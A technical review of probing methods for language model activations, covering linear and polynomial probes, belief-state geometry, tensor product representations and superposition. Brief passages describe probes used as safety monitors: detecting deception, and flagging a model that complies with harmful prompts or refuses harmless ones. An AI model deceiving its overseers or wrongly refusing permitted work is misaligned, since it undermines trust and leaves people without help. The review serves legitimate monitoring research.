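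So a network can compute an answer well without making it linearly decodable. Saurez and colleagues present this as evidence that linear structure comes from the architecture, against Jiang and colleagues' theory that it comes from training. But Jiang and colleagues also assume a linear readout, in their probability formula exp(f·g). The experiment replaces that readout, which removes an assumption of both theories, so it doesn't favour either one.

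### How much does the theorem add?

The theorem adds little to its assumptions. By definition, a communicable feature has a linear readout that works in every context, and the proof takes the direction of this readout as the feature's subspace. The theorem does not establish whether a given concept, such as harm or deception, has such a readout. The next token does, because the unembedding of a model that predicts well is itself a good linear probe for it.

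Saurez and colleagues argue separately that many features should be communicable. A typical vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, but the activations have only about 4,000 dimensions, so tokens can't all have perpendicular directions. They argue that the most efficient solution is to build each token's vector out of shared features, like "mammal" or "European", that rarely matter in the same context. This is plausible, but any 4,000 independent directions are enough to build every vector in a 4,000-dimensional space, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't by itself make the shared directions match human concepts. Saurez and colleagues also acknowledge that their result may not cover features that work through nonlinear gating, such as those that determine which tokens an attention block reads from.

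### Using a word as its own probe

A more surprising claim in the same work, the self-reference property, is that the activation for a word such as "France" points in the direction the network uses for the concept of France in any context. If this is true, researchers can find the direction without labelled examples.

The self-reference property doesn't follow from the theorem alone. Suppose the readout for France is w = (1, 0), the word has activation (1, 5), and the description with the Eiffel Tower has activation (1, −5). Both score 1, as the theorem requires, but their cosine similarity is −0.92. The proof of the property rules out such cases by assuming that the feature occupies a single direction and that the word expresses little else. Experiments are needed to test whether these assumptions hold in real models.

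In every attention head of LLaMA3-8B (each attention block has several heads that work in parallel), Saurez and colleagues compared class words with descriptions that don't mention the class. The class word was closer to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes in 86% to 98% of heads, depending on which of four datasets they used.

They then built classifiers from the class words. The simplest takes the activation of each class word, subtracts the average over all class words (which removes what they share, such as being a country) and scales the result to length 1. It assigns a new text to the class whose direction has the largest dot product with the text's activation. A second version also learns a matrix that moves the class words further apart, again without using any labelled texts. In LLaMA3-8B, the second version beat the simplest one on six of the eight tasks.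 The table shows the second version's accuracy in percent. The last column shows the accuracy of LLaMA3-8B's own answers, which the researchers obtained by comparing the probabilities it gave to the class names.

| Task | Guessing | LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 Small | LLaMA3-8B's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 17 | 94 | 90 | 86 | 26 | 100 |
| Countries | 20 | 80 | 78 | 89 | 57 | 79 |
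| Cartoon characters | 17 | 61 | 46 | 52 | 28 | 42 |
| Authors | 17 | 75 | 59 | 55 | 22 | 69 |
| Languages | 17 | 88 | 91 | 98 | 83 | 94 |
| Emotions | 17 | 54 | 55 | 51 | 21 | 68 |
| Fruits | 25 | 74 | 63 | 62 | 38 | 49 |
| Companies | 25 | 81 | 76 | 85 | 63 | 89 |

The probe is much more accurate than guessing on every task for the three larger models, so the directions given by class words are useful for these tasks. For GPT-2 Small, it is close to guessing on several tasks. On cartoon characters and fruits, the probe on LLaMA3-8B is much more accurate than the model's own answers, which suggests that the activations contain information that the model's answers to these prompts don't show.

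However, each number is for the best attention head. LLaMA3-8B has 1,024 heads, and finding the best one requires labelled texts, so the full procedure isn't label-free. Picking the best of so many also inflates the score if the same texts are used to pick the head and measure its accuracy. Saurez and colleagues left out supervised probes because these tended to overfit, so we can't tell from the table how much accuracy is lost by not training on labels.

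### The case against

Lee and colleagues object that several of the best-known proofs, including the one by Jiang and colleagues, apply only to the last layer. These proofs rely on the formula exp(f·g), where f is the activation just before the unembedding. Most probes read earlier layers, and in experiments, linear probes and steering tend to work best around the middle of the network. One study of a 28-layer model, on properties such as sycophancy and truthfulness, had its best results at layer 15. The proofs therefore cover a layer where the experimental evidence is weaker. Yang and colleagues' theory covers earlier layers, but it predicts that alignment keeps improving with depth if the targets have less interaction than the inputs, so it doesn't explain a peak in the middle either.

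There are also concepts that networks don't represent as single directions. Lee and colleagues list several:

- GPT-2 Small and Mistral-7B place the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle.
- GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA3 8B place numbers on a spiral when they add two-digit numbers.
- Some recurrent networks, an older type of language model, represent a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion.

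These examples refute the strong form, but they don't rule out linear probes. No single direction can represent the day of the week, because Sunday has to be next to Monday. A linear probe can still answer "Is it Wednesday?". If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the dot product with Wednesday's position is 1 for Wednesday and at most about 0.62 for any other day, so a cut-off of 0.8 works. In the modular division experiment, the linear probe succeeded precisely when the numbers formed a circle. The same arrangement can therefore count as linear or nonlinear, depending on whether the feature is "Wednesday or not" or "which day".

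The Othello network is another example, since linear probes read its pieces far better as "mine" and "yours" than as "black" and "white". This can happen if the network has one direction for whether a piece belongs to the player to move (m = 1 or −1) and another for whether black is to move (t = 1 or −1). A piece is black when m and t are equal, so its colour is the product m × t. No linear function of m and t can separate the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe would therefore be able to read whose piece it is but not its colour, even though m and t together determine the colour.

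This flexibility makes the weak form hard to falsify. If a probe for some concept fails, a defender can say that the concept isn't one of those the weak form covers, or look for a new definition that works. A result about one model also doesn't settle the question for new models. This is why Lee and colleagues tie each claim of linearity to one feature, model, layer and dataset. For example, the claim that a particular Othello network linearly encodes "black" in its fourth layer could turn out to be false, but that wouldn't show whether the network linearly encodes "mine".

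## Can the form of a probe be derived from a symmetry?

If the Othello network has one direction for "mine" and another for whose turn it is, a linear probe can't read a piece's colour, but a probe that multiplies two linear scores can. Once researchers allow products, it isn't obvious why they should exclude cubes, square roots or small neural networks. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor first work out how much two models' activations can differ if the models behave identically, then ask which families of probes are unaffected by such differences.

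### Two models with identical outputs

A token's score is the dot product of its row in the unembedding matrix U with the final activation h. Suppose a second model has its own activations h′ and its own matrix U′, but gives every token the same score on every input:

U′h′ = Uh

Here is an example with three tokens and activations with two entries. Model 1's activation is (x, y).

| Token | Row in model 1 | Row in model 2 | Score in both models |
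|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | x |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | y |
| C | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | x + y |

Model 2's row for token C is (1, 0), so C's score is the first entry of h′. Likewise, B's score is the second entry. The scores are the same in both models, so h′ must be (x + y, y) for every input. Therefore, model 2's activations are a fixed linear map of model 1's, even though we assumed only that the outputs match.

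With d entries, the argument needs d tokens. Pick d tokens whose rows in U are linearly independent, and let U_d and U′_d contain only those tokens' rows. Then

h′ = (U′_d)⁻¹ U_d h

and the matrix in front of h is the same for every input. Lee and Kondor's Theorem 2.1 has two conditions:

- Model 1's final activations, over all inputs, span all d dimensions. Otherwise more than one matrix could fit.
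- Both unembedding matrices have rank d, so every direction in activation space affects some token's score. If a direction affected no score, model 2 could store anything there, including information with no linear relation to h.

These conditions also exclude pairs of models with different widths. If a model with 4,096 entries per activation and one with 3,840 both meet the conditions, their scores can't be identical.

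Real models output probabilities, which don't change if every score for an input rises by the same amount. Subtracting one token's score from all the others removes this freedom, and the proof then works as before, provided that the differences between rows span all d dimensions in both models. Some models also add a fixed bias to each token's score. Appending a 1 to every activation turns the bias into an ordinary weight, and applying the theorem in d + 1 dimensions gives

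h′ = Gh + b

for an invertible matrix G and a fixed vector b. This is an affine map. The shift b comes only from the biases, and many language models, including LLaMA, have none in the unembedding.

Results of this kind predate Lee and Kondor's paper. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that a broad class of models is identifiable up to a linear map when the data are sufficiently diverse, and the theorem by Marconato and colleagues belongs to the same line of work. Lee and Kondor's contribution is to derive a restriction on probes from such results.

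### Which families of probes qualify?

Lee and Kondor require two things of a family of probes:

- *Stability.* If s(h) is a score in the family, then so is s(Ah + b), for every invertible matrix A and every shift b. Without this, the family might be able to read a property from one model but not from another that behaves identically.
- *Finite dimension.* The family consists of all weighted sums of some finite list of continuous functions. For linear probes on activations (x, y), the list is x, y and 1.

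They prove that only polynomials meet both requirements. Apart from the trivial family that contains only the zero score, every qualifying family consists of *all* polynomials up to some degree. Degree 1 gives the linear probes, and degree 2 adds every square and every product of two entries.

Activations with a single entry x show why. If the family contains eˣ, stretching x means it must also contain e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on. None of these is a weighted sum of the others, so weighted sums of a finite list of functions can't produce them all. If the family contains x² instead, shifting x gives (x + b)² = x² + 2bx + b², so it must also contain x and the constants. Stretching or shifting these functions gives only weighted sums of x², x and 1, so nothing more has to be added.

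The general proof has four steps:

1. The family contains shifted copies of each score, so it contains their differences and, in the limit, their derivatives.
2. A finite-dimensional family that is closed under derivatives can contain only polynomials multiplied by exponentials. (Sines and cosines count as exponentials with imaginary exponents.)
3. Stretching rules out the exponentials, as in the example.
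4. Mixing the entries, for instance by turning x² into (x + y)², brings in every term of the highest degree. Derivatives then bring in all the lower degrees.

The last step depends on the symmetry including shifts. If a model's unembedding has no biases, the symmetry consists only of linear maps, and a family of pure squares and products, with no linear or constant terms, would also be stable. For such models, Lee and Kondor require more stability than the symmetry justifies.

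The second requirement also limits which probes are allowed. Consider probes that are small neural networks with ten hidden units. If the coordinates change, the first layer's weights can absorb the change, so this family is stable. It is excluded only because it isn't closed under addition, since the sum of two such networks generally needs twenty hidden units. The symmetry therefore gives no reason to reject neural networks as probes. Lee and Kondor reject them because of the common worry that a very flexible probe might compute the answer itself. But a finite-dimensional family can be very flexible too. On activations with 4,096 entries, a full quadratic probe has about 8.4 million coefficients, while the network with ten hidden units has about 41,000.

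The two requirements leave two choices open. The first is the polynomial's degree. Polynomials of high enough degree can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so the theorem restricts a probe very little unless the researcher also keeps the degree low. The second is how to pick a probe from the family. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, like the mean difference, gives a probe that depends on the coordinates.

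### The XOR example

The simplest property that needs degree 2 is whether two binary features match. Let a and b each be 1 or −1, and let the label be "equal" or "different". (Computer scientists call the "different" case exclusive or, or XOR.) Any linear score has the form ua + vb + c:

| a | b | Label | Linear score | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Equal | u + v + c | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | Equal | −u − v + c | 1 |
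| 1 | −1 | Different | u − v + c | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | Different | −u + v + c | −1 |

The two "equal" scores average c, and so do the two "different" scores. If both "equal" pairs scored higher than both "different" pairs, the "equal" average would be higher too, so no choice of u, v and c separates the classes, although the product ab does.

If the four cases are equally common, every linear score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because one class's two scores either lie on either side of the other class's two scores or coincide with them. Accuracy can be higher. For example, the score a + b with a cut-off of 1 classifies three of the four cases correctly, missing only (−1, −1).

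Lee and Kondor tested this by embedding a and b in 64 dimensions with a random affine map. Over five runs, the average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) was 0.501 for a linear probe and 1.000 for a full quadratic probe. The linear probe didn't reach 75% because logistic regression minimizes cross-entropy rather than the number of errors, and on balanced data of this kind, cross-entropy is lowest when the probe ignores both features.

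They also tested higher degrees by placing 2N points evenly around a circle with alternating labels. With four points, this is XOR again. To classify every point correctly, a probe's score must change sign 2N times around the circle. A polynomial of degree k can cross zero on a circle at most 2k times, so the probe needs at least degree N. For every N from 2 to 8, probes of degree N − 1 did no better than chance, and probes of degree N were 98.5% to 99.5% accurate on held-out points.

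These experiments confirm the mathematics and the code, but they contain no trained network, so they aren't evidence about what networks represent.

### Low-rank quadratic probes

A full quadratic probe takes a lot of computation to train. On Pythia-70m, whose activations have 512 entries, Lee and Kondor needed 44 minutes to fit one that detects whether a word is singular or plural. A linear probe took 38 seconds and was about as accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 0.919 against the quadratic probe's 0.917. At 768 entries, the full quadratic probe needed more computation than they had allotted.

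Their alternative is the CP probe, named after the canonical polyadic decomposition of tensors. It builds the quadratic part from a few products of linear scores. With a single product (rank 1), the score is

s(h) = α(u·h + u₀)(v·h + v₀) + w·h + w₀

For the XOR example, u would read a and v would read b. When h has 4,096 entries, this probe has about 12,000 parameters instead of 8.4 million. Replacing h by Ah + b also preserves the probe's form, because each linear score becomes another linear score and a product of two remains a product of two.

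Sparse probes also save parameters, by allowing only a few of the possible squares and products, but a change of coordinates can turn one term into several. For example, replacing x by x + y turns x² into x² + 2xy + y². Lee and Kondor fitted a full quadratic probe and a sparse probe with 50 terms to a synthetic target, then changed the coordinates without retraining. Rewriting the full quadratic's coefficients gave the same scores, up to rounding error. When they held the sparse probe to its original 50 terms, its R² fell to −18.3, far worse than always predicting the average, which scores 0.

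CP probes don't strictly meet the theorem's requirements either, because the sum of two rank-1 probes generally has rank 2. They are a stable subset of the quadratic family, but small neural networks would be just as stable, so the case for CP probes has to rest partly on how well they work.

One experiment does favour them. Lee and Kondor reduced Pythia-70m's activations to 29 dimensions, applied 20 random affine maps and refitted every probe after each map. The targets were five combinations of grammatical features.

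| Probe | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation across coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.969 | 0.0008 |
| CP, rank 1 | 0.985 | 0.0011 |
| Full quadratic | 0.985 | 0.0040 |
| Small neural network | 0.848 | 0.1883 |

The neural network had about as many parameters as the CP probe. Since its family is stable in principle, its results probably varied so much because of the fitting, which sometimes seems to have failed badly. The linear probe was the least sensitive to coordinates and only 1.6 points behind, so degree 2 helped only a little, even on targets chosen for their interactions.

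### Tests on language models

To find out what degree a task needs in a real network, Lee and Kondor gave two Pythia models sentences such as "A is true. B is false. C is true." Linear probes classified the truth of each letter perfectly at every layer tested. A second classifier, called a head, then combined the three scores into an answer. Heads of degree 1 were enough for "A and B" and for "most of the three are true", while XOR needed degree 2. Deciding whether an odd number of the statements are true needed degree 3, which gave an AUROC of at least 0.999, compared with at most 0.68 for degree 2. The result was the same at every layer, and Lee and Kondor conclude that the degree is a property of the task, not the layer.

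But the heads received only the three scores. Once these are perfect, the logic of the task alone determines the degree. A probe on the full activation could need a lower degree, because the network might compute XOR and store the result along a separate direction, where a linear probe would find it. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that language models seem to do this even for features they have no obvious reason to combine. The evidence for small models is weaker. A commenter who tested Pythia-70m found that linear probes for XOR beat 75%, the accuracy they can reach when XOR isn't stored, only in the last layer at one point in training. If larger models do store such combinations, the degree a probe needs will depend on the model and the layer as well as the task.

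Lee and Kondor's main test on natural text is subject–verb agreement, as in "the dog barks" and "the dogs bark". They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical features, including number and tense, and applied each probe to both the subject and the verb. A head then had to predict from the 60 scores whether the two words agreed in number. The table shows the AUROC of three kinds of head.

| Model | Linear head | Full quadratic head | CP head, rank 1 | CP gain over linear |
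|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The full quadratic head overfitted, with a training AUROC of at least 0.995 for every model, so restricting it to rank 1 helped a lot. Using scores instead of the two words' raw activations also helped, since linear and bilinear probes on the raw activations reached only 0.64 to 0.72.

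However, agreement is quadratic by construction. If singular is 1 and plural is −1, the subject and verb agree when the product of their values is 1, which is the same problem as the XOR example. The two words in each pair also came from different sentences, so a probe couldn't use clues from a shared sentence. But this means the model never processed the two words together, so the activations can't show whether it tracks agreement. The experiment shows that a head that can multiply combines separate readings of two words better than one that can only add. The linear head may beat an AUROC of 0.5 simply because singular and plural aren't equally common. If three-quarters of the agreeing pairs were singular, counting the singular words in each pair would give 0.75.

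Two scores can also be combined without a polynomial. In a related test on Pythia-410m, Lee and Kondor tried a fixed rule that applies a cut-off to each word's score and checks whether the results match. Its balanced accuracy was 0.805, compared with 0.705 for a linear head and 0.863 for a quadratic one. The rule achieved nearly two-thirds of the quadratic head's gain over the linear head without any fitting of its own.

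The same approach could be useful for monitoring. A model makes a mistake if it complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so a monitor for mistakes has to compare the risk of the prompt with whether the model refused. On Qwen-2.5-7B, a linear head on these two scores had an AUROC of 0.906, and a rank-1 CP head had an AUROC of 0.976. This target is also quadratic by construction, but a developer might want to detect it anyway.

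Lee and Kondor also tested labels that require three grammatical features at once, such as a singular noun that is the subject. On these, a degree-2 probe scored only 0.2 to 2.0 points higher than a linear probe, and a degree-3 probe added at most another 0.1. So the large gains come from labels that depend on whether two features match, and for many other labels a linear probe is nearly as good.

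### Models that only roughly agree

Like the theorem by Marconato and colleagues, the derivation assumes an exact match that separately trained models don't achieve, so Lee and Kondor give an approximate version. Suppose the root-mean-square difference between two models' score vectors is at most ε, and the smallest singular value of the second model's unembedding matrix is at least σ. Then some linear map takes the first model's final activations to within a root-mean-square distance of ε/σ from the second's.

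The tightness of this guarantee depends on σ, which measures how strongly the scores respond to the direction that affects them least. If ε is 0.1, the activations match to within 0.2 when σ is 0.5, but only to within 10 when σ is 0.01, which may be too loose to be useful.

The scores also have to be close for every token, including very unlikely ones, which is a stricter condition than making similar predictions. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, their scores for it differ by about 6.9 relative to the other tokens. Yet this adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee similar representations, and that models arbitrarily close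 to the best possible fit can have entirely dissimilar ones. Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 had dissimilar representations even though they performed similarly well. The paper also defines a different distance between predictions, under which models that are close do have similar representations, up to a linear map. On synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations.

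Lee and Kondor's approximate theorem is therefore a good reply for models whose scores nearly match, but two models can perform equally well without having nearly matching scores. The theorem also covers only the relation between activations. Lee and Kondor don't prove an approximate version of the classification of probe families, so it's unclear how much a family would have to change if the symmetry held only roughly.

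### Layers before the last

The derivation covers only the last layer, as do several proofs of the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and Kondor's probes on Pythia, however, usually read the middle layer.

In many transformers, the exact symmetry of the residual stream is much smaller. LLaMA models, for example, divide the activation by its root-mean-square size before each block. Rotating the whole residual stream leaves this size unchanged, and the next weights can undo the rotation. Uniform rescaling is also harmless, because the division cancels it. But stretching some directions more than others changes the size by an amount that depends on the input, and no fixed weight matrix can undo that.

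A smaller symmetry group allows more families of probes. For example, rotation leaves the activation's length ‖h‖ unchanged and uniform rescaling multiplies it by a constant, so the multiples of ‖h‖ form a stable family with a single coefficient. But ‖h‖ involves a square root and isn't a polynomial, so the uniqueness result fails if rotations and rescaling are the only symmetries. The coordinates inside a feed-forward block are even less arbitrary, since the nonlinearity acts on each entry separately. A sparse probe on those entries could reflect how the network is built, even though the same probe on the final activation would depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

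Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have weaker or only approximate symmetries, which could allow richer families of probes. For those layers, their argument supports trying polynomials but doesn't rule out other kinds of probe.

### Independent evidence

No independent replication of these experiments seems to have appeared yet, but other researchers have arrived at polynomial probes for different reasons. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) proposes them as safety monitors that use an adjustable amount of computation. A monitor can start with the linear terms and compute higher-degree terms only when an input is hard to judge or more computing power is available. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses a low-rank quadratic probe of this type to test whether detecting deception requires nonlinear combinations of features. It keeps the rank low to limit the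 number of parameters, not to satisfy a symmetry.

*WAQS* (2026) gives a reason to stop at degree 2, at least for steering. To raise a linear score, developers add the same vector to every activation. For a quadratic score, the best direction to move in is an affine function of the activation, so developers can build the intervention into the model's existing weights with no extra computation per query. The paper proves that no higher degree has this property. In its tests on truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, quadratic steering did as well as or better than adding a constant vector. These results support using quadratic probes, but they don't test Lee and Kondor's symmetry argument, because a quadratic probe could work well for reasons unrelated to coordinates. For example, if two classes have Gaussian activations with different covariances, the most accurate score is quadratic in any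 fixed coordinate system.

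## Do methods derived from other theories beat a plain linear probe?

A theory about networks can help someone who builds probes in two ways. It can predict the geometry of the activations, which a probe can then test. It can also lead to a probe that detects a property better than logistic regression does, as Lee and Kondor's rank-1 probe did on labels that depend on whether two features match. Most of the evidence for other theories is about geometry rather than better detection. A theory can be right about the geometry without improving a monitor, because if it correctly predicts a linear arrangement, the ordinary linear probe is already the right tool.

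### Belief states

Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction that began with the study of chaotic systems, starts from the source of the data instead of the network. Suppose the source is a hidden Markov model, which is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Someone who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the state, so the best they can do is assign each state a probability and update the probabilities after every token. This list of probabilities is the *belief state*. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) proposed that transformers trained to predict the next token hold belief states in their activations.

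If η is the current belief, written as a row vector, the belief after token x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

The entry in row i, column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. The denominator, where 1 is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples is a source that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three hidden states correspond to what comes next. An observer who starts in the middle of the sequence has these beliefs:

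| Tokens seen | 0 comes next | 1 comes next | Random bit comes next | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the second row, the 0 was either the fixed 0 or a random bit that came out as 0. The fixed 0 is twice as likely, and a 1 always follows it. The first, third and fourth rows have the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for later ones. A network that kept only the next-token forecast would therefore lose information it needs one step later.

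The Mess3 process has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about its hidden state is three probabilities that add up to 1, which correspond to a point in a triangle. Anyone who knows the process can plot every belief before training a network, and the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3, then used linear regression to fit a map b ≈ Wh + c from h, the 64 entries of the final residual stream, to b, the three probabilities. The map turned the activations into a close copy of the fractal, even when fitted on 20% of the data and applied to the rest. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of the fitting.

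This map is a linear probe with three outputs. The theory supplies the exact target values, which the researchers calculated without looking at the network. Few other explanations would account for the same fractal, so the match is better evidence about the network than high accuracy on a yes-or-no label. But it doesn't show that the theory improves detection, since the probe is still an ordinary linear one.

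The theory does offer some help in choosing which layers to probe. Another source emits two random bits, then a bit that is 1 if they differ, and repeats. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. The final layer only has to produce that forecast, so it can discard the differences between such beliefs. No probe on a single layer, including the final one, recovered the geometry, but a probe on all layers at once did. Distances between beliefs in its output matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, while distances between next-token forecasts gave an R² of only 0.31.

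The theory doesn't explain why the map should be linear. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-designed transformer that solves this same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Optimal prediction therefore doesn't require a linear representation, although ordinary training seems to produce one.

### Other architectures and larger sources

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, repeated the test on transformers and three types of recurrent network, including LSTMs. Besides Mess3, they used two sources that no finite-state hidden Markov model can generate, although a more general kind of model describes each with a state of only three numbers. "Quantum" in the title refers to the mathematics of these models, and the networks ran on ordinary computers. In transformers and LSTMs, the similarities between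 pairs of beliefs matched the theoretical ones with an R² of at least 0.99.

They also fitted a rival target, the beliefs of a model that looks only at the last three tokens. R² for this target was between 0.36 and 0.88, depending on the source. Untrained networks fitted the predicted geometry poorly, so the result passes a check that many probing results fail.

Natural language presumably has a huge number of hidden states, and a belief over all of them wouldn't fit into the residual stream. A network could instead track separate aspects of the text separately. For example, a source with five independent parts, each with three states, has 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a belief over them varies in 242 dimensions. A network that tracks each part on its own needs two dimensions per part, or 10 in total. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026)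 derived both numbers in advance and trained transformers on synthetic sources of this size. By the end of training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas the joint arrangement would have needed 135 to account for the same share. Larger networks with 480 entries per activation, enough for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

The researchers also made the parts slightly dependent, so tracking them separately loses some information. The networks still learned the separate arrangement first and added dimensions later. This makes it more plausible that language models contain small, separate belief geometries, but the networks tested had a vocabulary of only 433 arbitrary tokens.

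### Belief states in natural text

Nobody knows the hidden states behind natural text, so nobody can compute the beliefs in advance. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) solved this problem by adding a hidden variable to the text. Jerpelea had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while steering it at every token along one of eight unrelated directions. At each new token, the direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Because Jerpelea knew both the ring and the model's token probabilities under each direction, he could compute the ideal beliefs exactly. A small transformer then learned from the text alone.

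A linear map from this transformer's activations to the ideal beliefs had an R² of 0.49 at the best layer. The map's top guess was the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. Jerpelea also trained a control network on text in which the variable could jump to any of the other seven states. This network reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the first network's score therefore comes from recognizing which direction is active, and the remaining 0.08 depends on knowing the ring. Consistent with this, the two networks did equally well on tokens before the variable's first switch, where knowing the ring doesn't help.

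The arrangement of the eight states also partly reflected the ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, again using only tokens before the first switch, because after a switch, leftover information about the previous state could create a ring by itself. At one layer, a circle with the states in their true order explained 38% of the variance between the averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control networks, the true order did no better than a typical one.

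Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B, an existing model, for beliefs that nobody had deliberately put there. The method groups the features of a sparse autoencoder into clusters and keeps those whose activity seems to fill a triangle or a tetrahedron. If such a shape represents a belief, an activation's position inside it should predict the next token better than any single feature in the cluster can. Five of 13 clusters passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples. According to the paper's text and scores, none of three randomly assembled clusters passed, although one caption says that one did.

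Levinson calls this evidence preliminary, and it is weak. Even if the way a cluster was assembled had no effect on whether it passed, there would be a 29% chance that none of the three random clusters were among the five that passed out of 16. A single feature is also an easy baseline to beat, because it provides only one number and a position in a triangle takes two. A linear probe on all of the cluster's features would be harder to beat.

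*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also studies existing language models and finds that their beliefs can lie on strongly curved surfaces. A linear map can't flatten a curved surface, so the simple picture from Mess3 may not apply to these models. The paper covers only numerical inputs so far.

### Probes built from roles and fillers

The theory of tensor product representations gives a linear probe its weights, whereas computational mechanics gives it a new target. Tensor product theory addresses a weakness in the idea that an activation is a plain sum of concept vectors. If it were, "the lawyer will see the doctor" and "the doctor will see the lawyer" would have the same activation, because they contain the same concepts.

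A tensor product representation binds each word (the filler) to its place in the sentence (the role). The binding of a filler vector f to a role vector r is the matrix frᵀ, which contains every product of an entry of f with an entry of r. The sentence is the sum of its bindings. For example, let lawyer = (1, 2), doctor = (3, 0), subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). If the lawyer is the subject and the doctor is the object, the two bindings and their sum are:

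| | Lawyer as subject | Doctor as object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 0 | 3, 3 | 4, 3 |
| Second row | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

To find the subject, we use the vector (1, −1), because its dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Multiplying the sum by it gives (4 − 3, 2 − 0) = (1, 2), which is the vector for the lawyer.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* uses this operation to construct probes. The researchers first train an encoder that builds such a matrix from known filler–role pairs and maps it linearly onto the network's activation. They then work backwards:

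1. Apply an approximate inverse of the encoder's linear map, which turns an activation back into a matrix.
2. Multiply the matrix by the vector that picks out the role, which gives a filler vector.
3. Score each word by the dot product of its own filler vector with the result.

All three steps are linear, so together they form an ordinary linear probe. The researchers compared these probes with trained ones in two settings. In the first, recurrent networks copied or reversed sequences of six numbers, and a separate probe read each position. In the second, the probes predicted the subject, verb or object of sentences like "the actor will see the chef". The table shows average accuracy in percent.

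| Network | Data | Trained probes | Constructed probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | Numbers | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| GRU | Numbers | 93.6 | 91.0 |
| LSTM | Numbers | 87.9 | 85.8 |
| ModernBERT | Sentences | 98.6 | 93.1 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Sentences | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3 | Sentences | 99.9 | 99.3 |

These averages summarize 45 pairs of probes. The constructed probe was worse in 33 pairs, equally good in seven and better in five. Both kinds are linear, so a constructed probe can beat a trained one only if training failed to find the best linear probe. That probably happened with the LSTM, where the constructed probe for the first number of a reversed sequence was 75.6% accurate and the trained one 65.9%.

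These results support the theory, because the constructed subject and object probes use the same vector for "lawyer" and still perform nearly as well as probes trained separately for each role. But there is little reason to switch to constructed probes for detection. They also need labels, since the encoder was trained on the correct subject, verb and object of nearly 24,000 sentences.

Constructed probes might have an advantage with combinations that are missing from the training data. If "professor" appears only as an object, a trained probe can't learn that it is a possible subject, but a constructed probe could combine the vector for "professor" with the subject role. The researchers held out 14 noun–role pairs to test whether the encoder generalizes in this way. It reconstructed activations with an average R² of 0.951 on sentences with the new pairs, compared with 0.973 on familiar ones.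 But they didn't report the constructed probes' accuracy on these sentences.

In the GRU, another type of recurrent network, the theory describes the activations well, but a linear probe cannot read them reliably. For the first number of a reversed sequence, even the trained probe was only 58.7% accurate. Yet when the researchers replaced the GRU's activation with the encoder's approximation, the network still reversed 99.96% of the sequences correctly, so its own decoder can recover a number that the linear probe often gets wrong. One likely reason for the probe's errors is that the encoder's matrix has 4,096 entries and the GRU's activation has only 256, so in general no linear map can recover the matrix exactly from the activation.

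### Superposition

Features are in *superposition* when a network encodes more features than its activations have dimensions. This can work if the features are sparse, meaning only a few are active at once, but it limits what a linear probe can read.

Suppose an activation has two entries and has to encode three features, whose strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃ are zero or positive. If their directions have equal length and are 120° apart, they add up to zero. Every linear score of the activation then has the form

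az₁ + bz₂ + cz₃ + a constant, where a + b + c = 0

So no probe can respond to feature 1 alone. If a is positive, at least one of the other weights must be negative.

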